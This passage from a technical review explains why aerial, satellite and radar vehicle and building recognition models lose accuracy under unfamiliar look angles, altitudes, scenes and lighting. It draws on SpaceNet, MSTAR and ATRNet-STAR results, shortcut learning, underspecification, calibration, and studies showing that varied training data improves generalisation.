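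Other models also declined. Trained on all views, the YOLT detector from the previous section's experiments fell from 0.49 near nadir to 0.20 on very oblique images, and Mask R-CNN, a general-purpose model, fell from 0.47 to 0.07 when outlining buildings. Weir and colleagues also calculated how well each model carried over to unfamiliar views. They divided its score on each unfamiliar group by the score of a version trained on that group, then averaged the results. Mask R-CNN averaged 0.78 and TernausNet 0.42. The measure is relative, so a model can average higher because the versions it is compared with score poorly. A user who needs to find buildings would still choose TernausNet despite its lower average.

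### Why the oblique views were harder

Oblique images are coarser, but resolution accounts for very little of the decline. Weir and colleagues reduced every image to a GSD of 1.67 metres, the coarsest in the collection, and trained and tested TernausNet again on all views. At this equal resolution, the model still had a far higher F1 score on near-nadir images (0.59, down from 0.62) than on very oblique ones (0.22, unchanged). Its average score fell only from 0.43 to 0.41.

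This result holds for buildings but probably not for vehicles. At a GSD of 1.67 metres, a 12-metre-wide house spans about 7 pixels, but a 4.5-metre car spans fewer than 3. In Van Etten's experiment with cars, lost detail became the main cause of failure when a car spanned fewer than about 5 pixels. The coarser GSD and the unfamiliar view would therefore both reduce accuracy for vehicles in oblique satellite images.

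The lean of buildings is a more likely cause, and the scoring rule magnifies its effect. The annotators drew their outlines on the 7.8° image, and the team used the same ground positions for every view, so a model had to mark where a building stands even when its roof appeared somewhere else. For a house 6 metres tall and 15 metres deep in the direction of the lean, the roof shifts by 2.8 metres at 25°, and an outline drawn exactly around the visible roof would have an IoU of 0.69 with the true footprint. At 54° the shift is 8.3 metres and the IoU is 0.29, so the outline would fail the test even though the model had found the house.

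Some of the decline thus reflects errors in placing buildings, and later work has reduced these errors. *DragOSM* (2025) scored roofs and footprints separately on another collection of aerial images. On the off-nadir images, U-Net, a standard network, had an F1 score 13.7% higher for roofs than for footprints. PolyFootNet, which predicts each roof together with its offset from the ground, narrowed the gap to 4.2%. The paper's own method, which moves existing map outlines into position, narrowed it to under 1%. A displaced outline may be good enough for an analyst who only wants to know whether a new building has appeared, but an error of 8 metres could matter a great deal for targeting.

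Models also did worse on south-facing views than on north-facing ones at similar look angles. South-facing images are taken looking towards the sun and show the shaded sides of buildings. In Atlanta on 22 December, the midday sun stands only about 33° above the southern horizon, so buildings cast shadows about one and a half times as long as they are tall. Models trained only on north-facing off-nadir images did especially badly on south-facing ones. Weir and colleagues suspect that light and shadows were the cause, but acknowledge that these models also had less training data.

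The satellite took no south-facing images beyond 32.5°, so all nine very oblique views face north, with the sun behind the camera. Only two of the seven off-nadir views face south. The low scores for very oblique images therefore come from the more favourable direction, and equally oblique views into the sun might well score even lower. The collection also cannot show how well any of the models would do in summer, when shadows are shorter and trees are in leaf.

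Between near-nadir and very oblique views, the F1 score fell by 0.41 in dense residential areas (from 0.66) and by 0.28 in industrial areas (from 0.51). Part of the difference may arise because industrial buildings tend to be wide and low, so their apparent lean shifts them by a smaller share of their width.

Training on varied angles did not help the model in an unfamiliar city. The all-view model, trained on 27 views of Atlanta, scored 0.01 on Las Vegas. A model trained on Las Vegas scored 0.62 there and 0.00 on the 7.8° images of Atlanta. Weir and colleagues describe this as a failure to generalise to unseen cities, although they tested only this pair. It was a demanding test, because Las Vegas is a desert city and much of Atlanta is wooded.

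### Roads in the same images

A second study of the same Atlanta images got better results from training on all angles. In *Road Network and Travel Time Extraction from Multiple Look Angles*, Van Etten, Shermeyer and colleagues (2020) trained networks to map roads and estimate driving speeds. They scored each predicted map by comparing travel times along its routes with those on the true map, where 1 is a perfect score. A model trained only on the most overhead image scored 0.57 on near-nadir views and did reasonably well up to about 25°, but its score dropped steeply beyond that. A model trained on all views scored above 0.5 from 32° facing south to 36° facing north and fell to about 0.2 at 53°.

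For roads, the all-view model matched the specialist in every group, including the very oblique one, where the building specialist had kept an advantage. Van Etten and colleagues trained every model for three days on the same type of processor, so the all-view model had no extra computing time, but it did have more distinct images to learn from.

The road score dropped by 65% between nadir and 53°, compared with 91% for buildings in published results. The two scores measure different things, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but the difference is large. The team suggests that context helps more with roads. A road that disappears behind a building usually comes out on the other side, so a model can fill the gap, but it can infer little about a hidden house from the neighbouring ones. Roads are also flat, so they do not appear to lean. Vehicles have neither advantage, because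 they have height and their surroundings give only weak evidence of whether one is parked behind a wall. South-facing views lowered the road scores as well.

### Why radar images change so sharply

Armed forces also rely on synthetic aperture radar, which works at night and through cloud. The radar sends out microwave pulses as it flies and combines the echoes into an image. Radar engineers usually describe the viewing angle by the depression angle, which is larger for a steeper view. Over flat ground, the depression angle and the look angle add up to 90°.

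A vehicle in a radar image often looks like a scatter of bright points. Flat metal reflects most of the radar pulse away unless it faces the radar directly, while corners, such as the one between a vehicle's side and the ground, reflect it back strongly. When the depression angle changes, some of these reflections fade and others appear, so the same vehicle can produce a different pattern of points. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis, 2020), a survey of recognition methods, concludes that methods matching these points are poorly suited to large changes in depression angle. A large depression angle can also strengthen the echoes from the surrounding ground, according to *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023).

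Height has two further effects. A vehicle blocks the pulses from reaching the ground behind it, which leaves a dark shadow as long as its height divided by the tangent of the depression angle. Radar also places each echo by its distance from the antenna. The top of a vehicle is closer to the antenna than its base, so it appears shifted towards the radar, whereas in a photograph it leans away from the camera. Engineers call this layover, and its extent on the ground is the height times the tangent of the depression angle. For a vehicle 2.5 metres tall:

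| Depression angle | Shadow length | Layover |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 9.3 m | 0.7 m |
| 30° | 4.3 m | 1.4 m |
| 45° | 2.5 m | 2.5 m |
| 60° | 1.4 m | 4.3 m |

At a viewing angle of 15°, most vehicles cast a shadow that is longer than the vehicle and outlines its profile. At 60°, the shadow has almost disappeared and the image of the vehicle is distorted.

### MSTAR and its operating conditions

Most public evidence on radar and depression angle comes from the MSTAR programme. Its public images show ten types of military vehicle, including the T-72 tank, from all sides and at a resolution of about 30 centimetres. The usual MSTAR test uses what researchers call standard operating conditions, meaning that the training and test images were taken in similar circumstances. Researchers train a model on images taken at a depression angle of 17° and test it on images of the same vehicle types at 15°.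 Modern networks get about 99% right, but a two-degree difference is too small to show much about robustness to angle.

Extended operating conditions differ more from the training images. Keydel and colleagues list changes in depression angle and squint (how far forwards or backwards the radar points), turned turrets and other movable parts, different equipment, partial concealment, and variation between vehicles of the same type. The programme planned to handle these conditions with three-dimensional models of the targets. Software would predict how a T-72 should look from the current angle and compare that with the image, so it wouldn't need a measured example from that angle. The deep networks that now dominate the benchmark learn from measured examples instead.

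The public MSTAR images allow only a limited test of steeper views, because they show just a few of the vehicle types at 30° and 45°. Kechagias-Stamatis compared published methods trained on three vehicle types at 17°. Their average accuracy was 98% at 30° and 76% at 45°, and the best method reached 92% at 45°. Few of these methods were deep networks, but *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) reports a similar result for one at 30°, with 96.4% accuracy on four vehicle types. These figures suggest that a 13° change barely reduces accuracy and a 28° change reduces it substantially, but a model choosing among only three or four vehicle types can succeed with a crude representation of each.

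### The case against MSTAR as a benchmark

A more serious problem is that a model can score well on MSTAR using only the ground around the vehicle. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a network that got 99.1% right on the standard task. Shaya then blacked out the central part of every training and test image, leaving only a narrow frame of ground, and trained the network again. It still identified the missing vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The ground evidently differs enough between vehicle types to identify them. Researchers had reported this weakness as early as 2004, but MSTAR remained the main benchmark.

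The vehicle alone was also enough for a score of 98.5%, so the experiment does not prove that networks ignore it. But a high MSTAR score cannot show whether a network relies on the vehicle or the ground around it. The good results at 30° are also in doubt, since a model might recognise the patch of ground at both angles.

Milligan (2026), in *On the Utility and Limitations of the MSTAR Dataset*, adds that every MSTAR image contains one centred vehicle against a plain background. Milligan considers the dataset useful for developing and debugging models but a poor guide to their performance in operations. The argument is sound, but the main experiment is hard to interpret. Milligan reports that a network's accuracy fell from 93% on MSTAR to 41% on a newer collection, ATRNet-STAR, and lists T-72s and other military vehicles among the newer images. The published ATRNet-STAR contains only civilian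 vehicles, so it is unclear which images produced the 41%.

### Newer radar results by angle

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATRNet-STAR*, present a dataset meant to replace MSTAR. They flew a radar on a drone over 40 types of car, bus, truck and special vehicle in five kinds of terrain, at depression angles of 15°, 30°, 45° and 60°. When training and test images came from all four angles, the best model was right 96.4% of the time. When the team trained only on images at 15°, the best model's accuracy was 63.2% at 30°, 45.1% at 45° and 21.3% at 60°. Changing the radar's frequency band lowered accuracy much less, with the best model at 89.2%. Accuracy fell further when the test images showed vehicles from new sides, and models trained on one sixth of the full circle around each vehicle got at most 29% right on the rest.

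Shaya used the same collection to test every pairing of angles. Each network learned from 230 images of each vehicle type, so the amount of data stayed fixed. The table gives accuracy in per cent for networks trained at a single angle, where guessing would give 2.5%:

| Training angle | Tested at 15° | Tested at 30° | Tested at 45° | Tested at 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | – | 54.6 | 41.0 | 22.4 |
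| 30° | 58.5 | – | 71.0 | 30.0 |
| 45° | 47.4 | 71.9 | – | 41.6 |
| 60° | 29.7 | 38.7 | 49.8 | – |

On held-out images from their own training angle, these networks scored between 83% and 89%. Across all the combinations of training angles that Shaya tried, accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Moving between 30° and 45° reduced accuracy far less than moving from 45° to 60°, although both are changes of 15°. Shaya suggests that shadows, layover and the main reflections change fastest in steep views. The geometry supports this for layover, but shadows shorten fastest in shallow views. The spacing needed between training angles therefore depends on where in the range they lie, as discussed in the section on planning.

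Liu and colleagues trained on about three times as many images at 15° as Shaya did. Their best model was 9 percentage points more accurate than Shaya's at 30° and 4 points more accurate at 45°, but 1 point less accurate at 60°. The training methods also differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that extra images from a single angle help mainly with nearby angles.

Shaya's last experiment resembles the position of a military with a good but incomplete image library. The network had seen 30 vehicle types at both the original angle and the test angle, but another 10 only at the original angle. With the two angles 45° apart, it identified those 10 types correctly 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when it had seen no type at the test angle. Filling in most of the library therefore made the missing types harder to recognise. The network labelled 89.5% of their images as one of the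 30 better-covered types, apparently because it had learned to associate the look of the steeper test angle with those types. Shaya describes these errors as confident misidentifications, but the experiment recorded only the names the network chose, not its confidence. Even so, an analyst would see the name of a known vehicle and could not tell from it that the library had a gap.

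## Why a model trained on narrow imagery fails elsewhere

Much of the loss in drone, satellite and radar images follows from what training optimises. Training reduces the average loss over the training images:

average loss = (loss on image 1 + loss on image 2 + … + loss on image N) ÷ N

Images from an altitude or angle outside the collection don't contribute to this sum, so training can settle on weights that give poor results for them without raising the average. The usual test does not reveal this, because testers score the model on images held out from the same collection. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) point out in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that such a test supports a guarantee only about average performance on more images of the same kind.

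Suppose every training image comes from one altitude, at which cars are 20 pixels long and trucks 40. The rule "anything longer than 30 pixels is a truck" makes no errors on these images. If the aircraft descends to half the altitude, cars become 40 pixels long and the rule labels them all as trucks. If trucks are 3.6 times as long as they are wide and cars 2.5 times, a rule based on shape, "anything more than three times as long as it is wide is a truck", makes no errors at either altitude. But both rules have the same average loss on the training images, so nothing in those images favours the shape rule.

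The shape rule fails when the angle changes. At a look angle of 60°, distances on the ground along the line of sight appear half as long as equal distances across it. If we ignore its height, a truck pointing away from the camera then looks only 1.8 times as long as it is wide, so the rule labels it a car. A real network combines thousands of features instead of applying one rule, but its training loss also doesn't penalize features that work only on the training imagery.

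### What the network's design provides

A network's design determines some of its behaviour on new images. A convolutional network, the standard type for images, slides small grids of weights called filters across the image and calculates the same weighted sum at every position. If the image shifts by a few pixels, the same neighbourhoods recur in new places and the filter's output shifts with them, a property called equivariance, as *Land cover mapping at very high resolution with rotation equivariant CNNs* (2018) explains. A filter that responds to the corner of a truck at the top left of an image will also respond to it at the bottom right.

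Equivariance is only approximate, even for changes in position. Many networks save computation by applying a filter only at every second pixel, so shifting the image by one pixel changes the neighbourhoods the filter covers. *Learning Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020) concludes that most modern convolutional networks are not perfectly equivariant, although they can learn to recognise an object wherever it appears.

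Standard networks have no such built-in property for size or rotation. A filter that matches a two-pixel gap between a truck's cab and trailer will not match the gap when it is ten pixels wide or the truck has turned by 45°. The network needs other filters for those cases, and it learns them only if the training images include examples of them. Sun and Blu (2023), in *Empowering Networks With Scale and Rotation Equivariance Using A Similarity Convolution*, built a network that handles both changes by design.

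No similar design can fully solve the problem of look angle. Rotating an overhead picture of a truck produces every heading the truck could have, but it never shows the wheels. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) found that networks trained on rotated copies of their images performed well when objects were rotated within the picture, but still performed poorly when objects turned in three dimensions.

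### Shortcuts

When several features predict the label, a network may rely on one that has little to do with the object. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. Suppose that nearly every aircraft in a training set stands on a runway or a concrete apron, and few pictures show empty concrete. The texture of concrete then predicts "aircraft" almost as well as wings do. A model that relies on it may miss an aircraft parked on grass and raise false alarms on an empty apron. Coarser images could worsen this problem, because concrete remains recognisable at resolutions that erase the shape of a small aircraft. *Impact of Label Types on Training SWIN Models with Overhead Imagery* (2023) describes real cases in which classifiers used water or sky to recognise boats or planes.

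Some of these correlations exist in the world and others arise from the way people collect images, a distinction drawn in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024). Aircraft, for example, tend to park on concrete. A type of tank, however, may appear on only one kind of soil because a crew filmed it in one field on one day, and that correlation disappears when the tank moves elsewhere. Real correlations are more useful, but they also mislead. *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026) notes that relying on the surroundings helps on average but hurts on the exceptions. An adversary can deliberately create such exceptions by dispersing aircraft to roads and fields.

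The ground around the vehicles in MSTAR is a shortcut of this kind, and Shaya found the same problem in the newer ATRNet-STAR, where guessing would be right 2.5% of the time. Shaya trained networks on images from two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, then tested them on factory, urban and woodland scenes. Some networks received whole images, and others received images with either the vehicle or its surroundings blacked out. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

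| Visible part of the image | Held-out images, training scenes | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 96.8 | 22.8 |
| Surroundings only | 75.6 | 6.9 |
| Vehicle and nearest ground | 94.7 | 30.8 |

The surroundings alone were enough to identify three in four vehicles in the training scenes but were almost useless elsewhere. Hiding them raised accuracy in new scenes by 8 points, so they had been misleading the network. Yet networks that saw only the vehicle and the nearest ground still lost 64 points in new scenes, so the distant background explains only a small part of the failure. The ground close to the vehicle may explain more, because it still filled most of the visible square, which was 80 pixels wide, while the typical box around a vehicle was only 45 pixels wide.

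Earlier training on a broad set of images did not remove the shortcut. Shaya repeated the tests with SARATR-X, a foundation model (a large network that others can adapt to their own tasks). Its developers had trained it on about 180,000 radar images. With the vehicle hidden, it scored 67.5% on the collection's standard test, compared with 63.3% for a network first trained on photographs, so it got even more information from the background. In the new scenes it got only 16.8% right. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, also found shortcuts in foundation models, on images where texture matters more than shape. Large models could reduce the problem, but they need a lot of computing power.

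### Equal test scores, different models

The two truck rules score equally well on the training images but give different answers elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that score equally well on the usual test. To measure the effect, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, on the ImageNet photographs. The copies differed only in the seed for the random numbers used in training.

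On ordinary test photographs, the 50 copies averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, which resemble coarser-resolution images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If the scores followed a bell curve, the best and worst copies would be about half a point apart on ordinary images and 11 points apart on pixelated ones. A copy's ordinary score was almost no help in predicting its pixelated score, so a team that chose the best model on the usual test would be choosing nearly at random for coarse images.

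The team also tested a larger model first trained on 300 million photographs. It averaged 55.5% on the pixelated images, and its standard deviation fell to 0.8 points, still about nine times as large as on ordinary images.

Underspecification means that several solutions reduce the training loss equally, so chance determines which one each copy of the model learns, and the copies fail differently. When a shortcut improves the training score, every copy tends to learn it, and they all fail in similar ways. Only the spread between copies is evidence of underspecification here. The much larger average drop of 56 points also reflects the detail that pixelation destroys and the lack of pixelated training images. Many of the experiments on aerial images trained only one copy per setting, so they cannot show how much of a result was due to chance.

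### Tests of newer models on unusual views

These experiments used older classifiers, and newer models learn from far larger collections. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, tested five large image classifiers and seven vision-language models, which take an image and a question and usually answer in text. The team showed each model computer-made images of 51 everyday objects, upright and turned in three dimensions, and offered two possible names. Guessing would be right half the time. Some of the results, in per cent:

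| | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |
| People, unlimited time | 98.0 | 98.9 |

The team chose nearly half of the rotated images because they had fooled another network, which made the test harder than random rotation. The classifiers averaged 80% on the remaining rotated images. One of the five, though trained on 3.6 billion photographs, scored only 70.1% on the full set of rotated images. Gemini's result shows that a neural network can handle unusual views, but the experiment can't show whether more varied training images or something else made this possible.

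Models trained on ground-level photographs do poorly on aerial images. In *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?*, Tsourveloudis (2026) took five detectors that accept class names as text and tested them on aerial and satellite images without further training. The best, OWLv2, had an F1 score of 0.28 and missed three quarters of the objects. Tsourveloudis points out that overhead images lack the side features these models rely on, such as a car's wheels, but concludes that confusion between 80 class names was the main problem. When another detector, Grounding DINO, received only the names of classes present in each image, its F1 score rose from 0.005 to between 0.06 and 0.07. It still missed at least 96% of the objects, so confusion over names cannot be the whole explanation.

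The most recent models also lose accuracy as a drone climbs or its camera tilts down. *RSLiveBench-UAV* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models with questions about drone photographs of vehicles, taken for the study at several heights and angles, and analysed the results of 12 models by height and angle. All 12 scored lower with the camera pointing straight down than with it 30° below the horizontal, and ten scored lower at 80 to 120 metres than at 40 metres or less. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest overall, lost 11.8 points with the change in angle and 15.8 with the change in height.

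These figures average eight tasks, including guessing the weather and the time of day, so they do not measure recognition alone. Besides unfamiliarity, lost detail and hidden surfaces may explain part of the drop. The team ran GPT-6 Astra at its lowest reasoning setting. A higher setting raised its score from 57 to 77 on the task of working out the drone's direction from a vehicle.

Naming a car's make and model was hard for every system. GPT-6 Astra scored 14 out of 100 from single images and 26 when Zhou and colleagues combined its answers for several views of the same vehicle. Military users who need to tell a T-72 from a T-90 face a similar problem.

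Overhead views are not always harder. In *AeroGround* (2026), models had to combine an aerial image with views from the ground. They averaged 35.3% with overhead images and 35.8% with front views, while the strongest model scored 55.6% with overhead images and 49.9% with front views. An overhead view shows the layout of a scene clearly, which matters more for this task than for recognising a vehicle.

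Altitude can also affect models by changing how large objects appear. *TDBench* (2025) used simulated scenes to test vision-language models at altitudes from 5 to 150 metres. Accuracy generally fell with altitude, but it peaked at 5 metres for bicycles and motorcycles, 10 metres for cars and 15 metres for trucks and buses. Detail is greatest at the lowest altitude, so the peaks at 10 and 15 metres suggest that the models do best when an object fills a familiar share of the image. Another possible explanation is that a large vehicle such as a bus may extend beyond the frame when seen from 5 metres.

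### How the mix of conditions changes the average

A single test score can hide all of these failures, because it depends on how often each condition appears in the test. For a measure such as accuracy, the overall figure is a weighted sum:

overall accuracy = sum over conditions of (share of images × accuracy in that condition)

The same formula holds for error, which is one minus accuracy. Suppose that a model's accuracy is 0.9 at low altitude, 0.7 at medium altitude and 0.3 at high altitude, and that its users fly higher than its testers did:

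| Altitude | Accuracy | Share of test images | Contribution | Share in deployment | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.9 | 80% | 0.720 | 10% | 0.09 |
| Medium | 0.7 | 15% | 0.105 | 30% | 0.21 |
| High | 0.3 | 5% | 0.015 | 60% | 0.18 |
| Overall | | | 0.84 | | 0.48 |

The model performs as well at each altitude as it did in the test, so this drop from 0.84 to 0.48 comes entirely from the change in the mix of altitudes. Testers who know the accuracy at each altitude and the planned mix can predict the lower figure before anyone uses the model. This prediction assumes that nothing else changes within each altitude band, and it works only for measures that average in this way. AP does not, because it ranks the boxes from all the images together.

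If the training set has the same mix as the test, the formula also shows why accuracy may be low in a condition that is present but rare. Halving the error at high altitude, from 0.70 to 0.35, would reduce the overall error on this mix by only 0.0175, from 0.16 to about 0.14. Reducing the error at low altitude from 0.10 to 0.078 would achieve the same. In deployment, the high-altitude improvement would cut the overall error by 0.21, from 0.52 to 0.31. Training minimises a loss weighted by the training mix, so errors in the rare condition have little influence on the model's weights.

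A condition absent from both the training and test images has zero weight in the test score, so the score would be the same whether the model's accuracy in that condition were 0.3 or zero. Reweighting the average to match the deployment mix cannot help, because nobody has measured accuracy in the missing condition. The SpaceNet model trained only on near-nadir views was in this position, and the testers discovered its collapse on very oblique views only because they had such images.

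A model may score poorly in a rare condition because it saw too few training examples or because the images contain too little detail. Training another model mainly on that condition can distinguish between these explanations, as in Van Etten's resolution experiment.

### Why confidence stays high

A network calculates its confidence from the same features as its answer. In a simple case with two classes, it adds up the evidence into a score and converts the score into a number between 0 and 1:

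confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

Suppose that the length rule from the start of the section gives each vehicle a "truck" score of 0.3 × (length in pixels − 30). The table shows what happens to a car as the aircraft descends:

| Altitude | Length of car | Score | Confidence that it is a truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training altitude | 20 pixels | −3 | 0.05 |
| Half | 40 pixels | 3 | 0.95 |
| One third | 60 pixels | 9 | 0.9999 |

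The rule becomes more confident as the images move further from its training data. The formula has no term for how unfamiliar an image is, so a high score means only that the image strongly shows features the network associates with a class. Real networks do not always become more confident on unfamiliar images, but ordinary training does nothing to prevent this.

Expected calibration error measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. To calculate it, researchers group predictions with similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. For example, suppose half the predictions have a confidence near 0.9 and are right 70% of the time, and the other half have a confidence near 0.6 and are right 55% of the time. The gaps are 0.20 and 0.05, so the error is 0.125.

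The usual correction, temperature scaling, divides every score by a constant before the conversion. Engineers choose the constant that makes confidence best match accuracy on held-out images. The correction doesn't change the ranking of the two classes, so it can't turn a wrong answer into a right one. One constant also can't suit every condition. Dividing the scores in the table by 2 would make the rule's confidence too low at the training altitude, but its wrong answer at one third of that altitude would still have 99% confidence.

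Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested the correction on ImageNet classifiers. They distorted the test photographs in 16 ways, including blur, at five levels of severity. The table gives the calibration error across these 80 conditions:

| Method | Median | Exceeded in a quarter of conditions |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling on familiar images | 0.072 | 0.129 |
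| Average of ten networks | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Recalibration on familiar images removed about 30% of the median error, and it helped less as the distortion grew. Averaging ten separately trained networks removed about 70%. Averaging probably works because of underspecification, which means that networks that agree on familiar images often disagree on unfamiliar ones, so their average confidence falls. It should therefore help less when all ten rely on the same shortcut. If Simpson's two figures for the Air Force model were its average confidence and its accuracy, the calibration error was at least 0.65, far above what was typical in this experiment.

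Good calibration on several familiar sensors does not guarantee good calibration on a new one. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects eye disease in retinal photographs, changing only the random seed. Two copies that they compared in detail had nearly identical calibration on four camera types represented in the training data, but clearly different calibration on a fifth type absent from that data.

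A domain shift can also make detectors miss objects or misplace boxes. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detection across different kinds of image, notes that a detector may become overconfident or underconfident, and that this error can vary with the object's class and size. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), recalibration made a detector's confidence more reliable in foggy street scenes, but fog still made its boxes less accurate. The same paper warns that a confidence threshold tuned on familiar images does not guarantee any particular miss rate on new ones. An analyst who keeps such a threshold after a change of altitude may therefore miss far more vehicles than the original test suggested.

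Direct evidence for aerial detectors is scarce. The HIT-UAV dataset contains infrared drone images taken at altitudes of 60 to 130 metres and from a range of camera angles, but *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) points out that recent work on detecting people in these images reports accuracy without checking whether the confidence is reliable. The paper changes the training loss because the same team had earlier found that rescaling confidence after training could not correct the problem.

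## What varied data adds that more data does not

The previous section's rule that anything longer than 30 pixels is a truck makes no errors on images from one altitude, so a hundred times as many of those images would not improve it. If half the images instead come from half that altitude, cars are 20 or 40 pixels long and trucks are 40 or 80. An object 40 pixels long is then equally likely to be a car or a truck, and any rule with a single length threshold gets at least a quarter of the images wrong. The rule based on shape still makes no errors, so training favours it.

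Adding images from a second altitude gives the model examples from that altitude and also pushes it towards a feature that should work at altitudes missing from the collection. If learned features do carry over to new conditions, a military may need to collect only a well-chosen sample of conditions. Otherwise, the training set needs examples of every condition the model will meet.

Variety weakens shortcuts in the same way. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of tanks and trucks, with 95% of the tanks on sand and 95% of the trucks on grass, and that a vehicle's shape identifies it correctly 90% of the time. The ground is then a better guide than shape, however many images of this kind the collectors add. If both vehicles appear equally often on both surfaces, the ground identifies the vehicle correctly only 50% of the time, no better than guessing, and the model has to rely on shape.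 If only the tanks appear equally often on both, the ground still identifies the vehicle correctly 72.5% of the time, so varying the surface for one vehicle is not enough.

### Experiments with a fixed number of images

Varied collections are usually also larger, so it is hard to tell whether variety or size helped. Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, separated the two. They arranged images in a grid, with object types as rows and viewpoints as columns, and set aside one cell in every row and column for testing. They trained networks on more and more of the remaining cells while keeping the total number of images constant, so every added combination left fewer images of the others. The networks had to identify both the object type and the viewpoint.

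One dataset supplied 70,000 training photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable. They showed six vehicle types, including tanks and helicopters, from six directions, which makes 36 combinations of type and direction. Dividing the photographs among half of these combinations gives about 3,900 of each, while dividing them among all 30 not held out for testing gives about 2,300. Another dataset supplied 3,400 computer-generated street scenes showing five car models.

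Networks trained on more combinations did substantially better on the combinations kept for testing, and somewhat worse on those they had trained on. The team had set the size of each training set by adding images until performance on unseen combinations stopped improving, so more images of the same combinations would have helped little.

Madan and colleagues tested whether adding viewpoints to a training set helps only because one of them is then more likely to be close to the test viewpoint. They added the nearest viewpoints first and more distant ones later. Accuracy on the unseen combinations kept rising even though the added images looked less and less like the test images. Variety also helped networks trained only on views of cars from the front round to the side to recognise the same car models from the side round to the back.

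The team then looked at individual neurons, the units inside a network whose output rises when a particular feature is present. For recognising objects, a useful neuron should be selective (active for one type of object and quiet for others) and invariant (equally active for that type from every viewpoint). With activity scaled from 0 to 1, they measured both:

selectivity = (a − b) ÷ (a + b)

invariance = 1 − (highest activity − lowest activity)

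specialisation = √(selectivity × invariance)

Here a is the neuron's average activity for its preferred type, and b is its average for all other types. The highest and lowest activity are its extremes for the preferred type across viewpoints. Suppose a neuron is fully active for a tank seen from the side and silent for everything else. Its selectivity is 1, but its invariance is 0, so its specialisation is 0. It does not help to recognise a tank seen from the front. A neuron whose activity for tanks stays between 0.7 and 0.9, with an average of 0.8, and averages 0.2 for other types has a selectivity of 0.6, an invariance of 0.8 and a specialisation of 0.69. The typical specialisation score rose with the number of combinations in training, as did accuracy on unseen combinations. This is a correlation, but it is consistent with the idea that varied training data favours features that still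 work when the viewpoint changes.

The viewpoints in these experiments were directions around the object, which correspond more to a vehicle's heading in an overhead image than to look angle. The networks also did not have to find small objects in a large scene. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the mechanism than for how much varied data would help an aerial detector.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, tested the effect of adding training images without adding new combinations of properties. They trained networks on images that combined two properties, such as colour and shape, using only a few of the possible pairings. They increased the number of training images from 7,500 to 30,000 on two of the four image collections, and to as many as 120,000 on the other two. The networks were almost perfect on familiar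 pairings, but accuracy dropped by 60% to 80% on new ones.

Adding pairings worked much better. Networks trained on less than about 10% of the possible pairings did no better than chance on the rest. Those trained on a quarter to three quarters got 60% to 80% right, and those trained on more than three quarters exceeded 90% on most of the collections. These figures are somewhat inflated because the team chose the best version of each network by testing it on the unseen pairings.

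Uselis and colleagues traced the improvement to how networks represent images internally. Networks trained on many pairings came close to an additive code, in which the numbers representing a red square are roughly a "red" part plus a "square" part. The team proved that two pairings for each value are enough to handle all the others if the code is perfectly additive. For ten vehicle types and ten views, that would be 20 of the 100 combinations. But the networks developed a strongly additive code only after training on most of the pairings, so the proof does not justify collecting just 20. Large pretrained models did better than networks trained from scratch, though they also improved with more pairings.

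### Why CLIP is robust

Developers might hope to get variety without planning for it by training on an enormous number of web images. The best-known test case is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. Most ImageNet classifiers lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on a newly collected version of the ImageNet test, whereas CLIP models lose about 6. CLIP models are also unusually good at recognising objects in sketches and paintings.

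In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) investigated the cause of CLIP's robustness. Because better models usually do better on every test, they measured effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on a harder test minus the accuracy that ordinary ImageNet models with the same standard score would have. Earlier studies had found that training on a random part of a collection lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged, so size alone could not explain the difference. To test the role of captions, the team recovered the original text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs and trained models on the same photographs with either captions or class labels. The captions made no real difference to robustness. The team concluded that the main cause was CLIP's more diverse training images.

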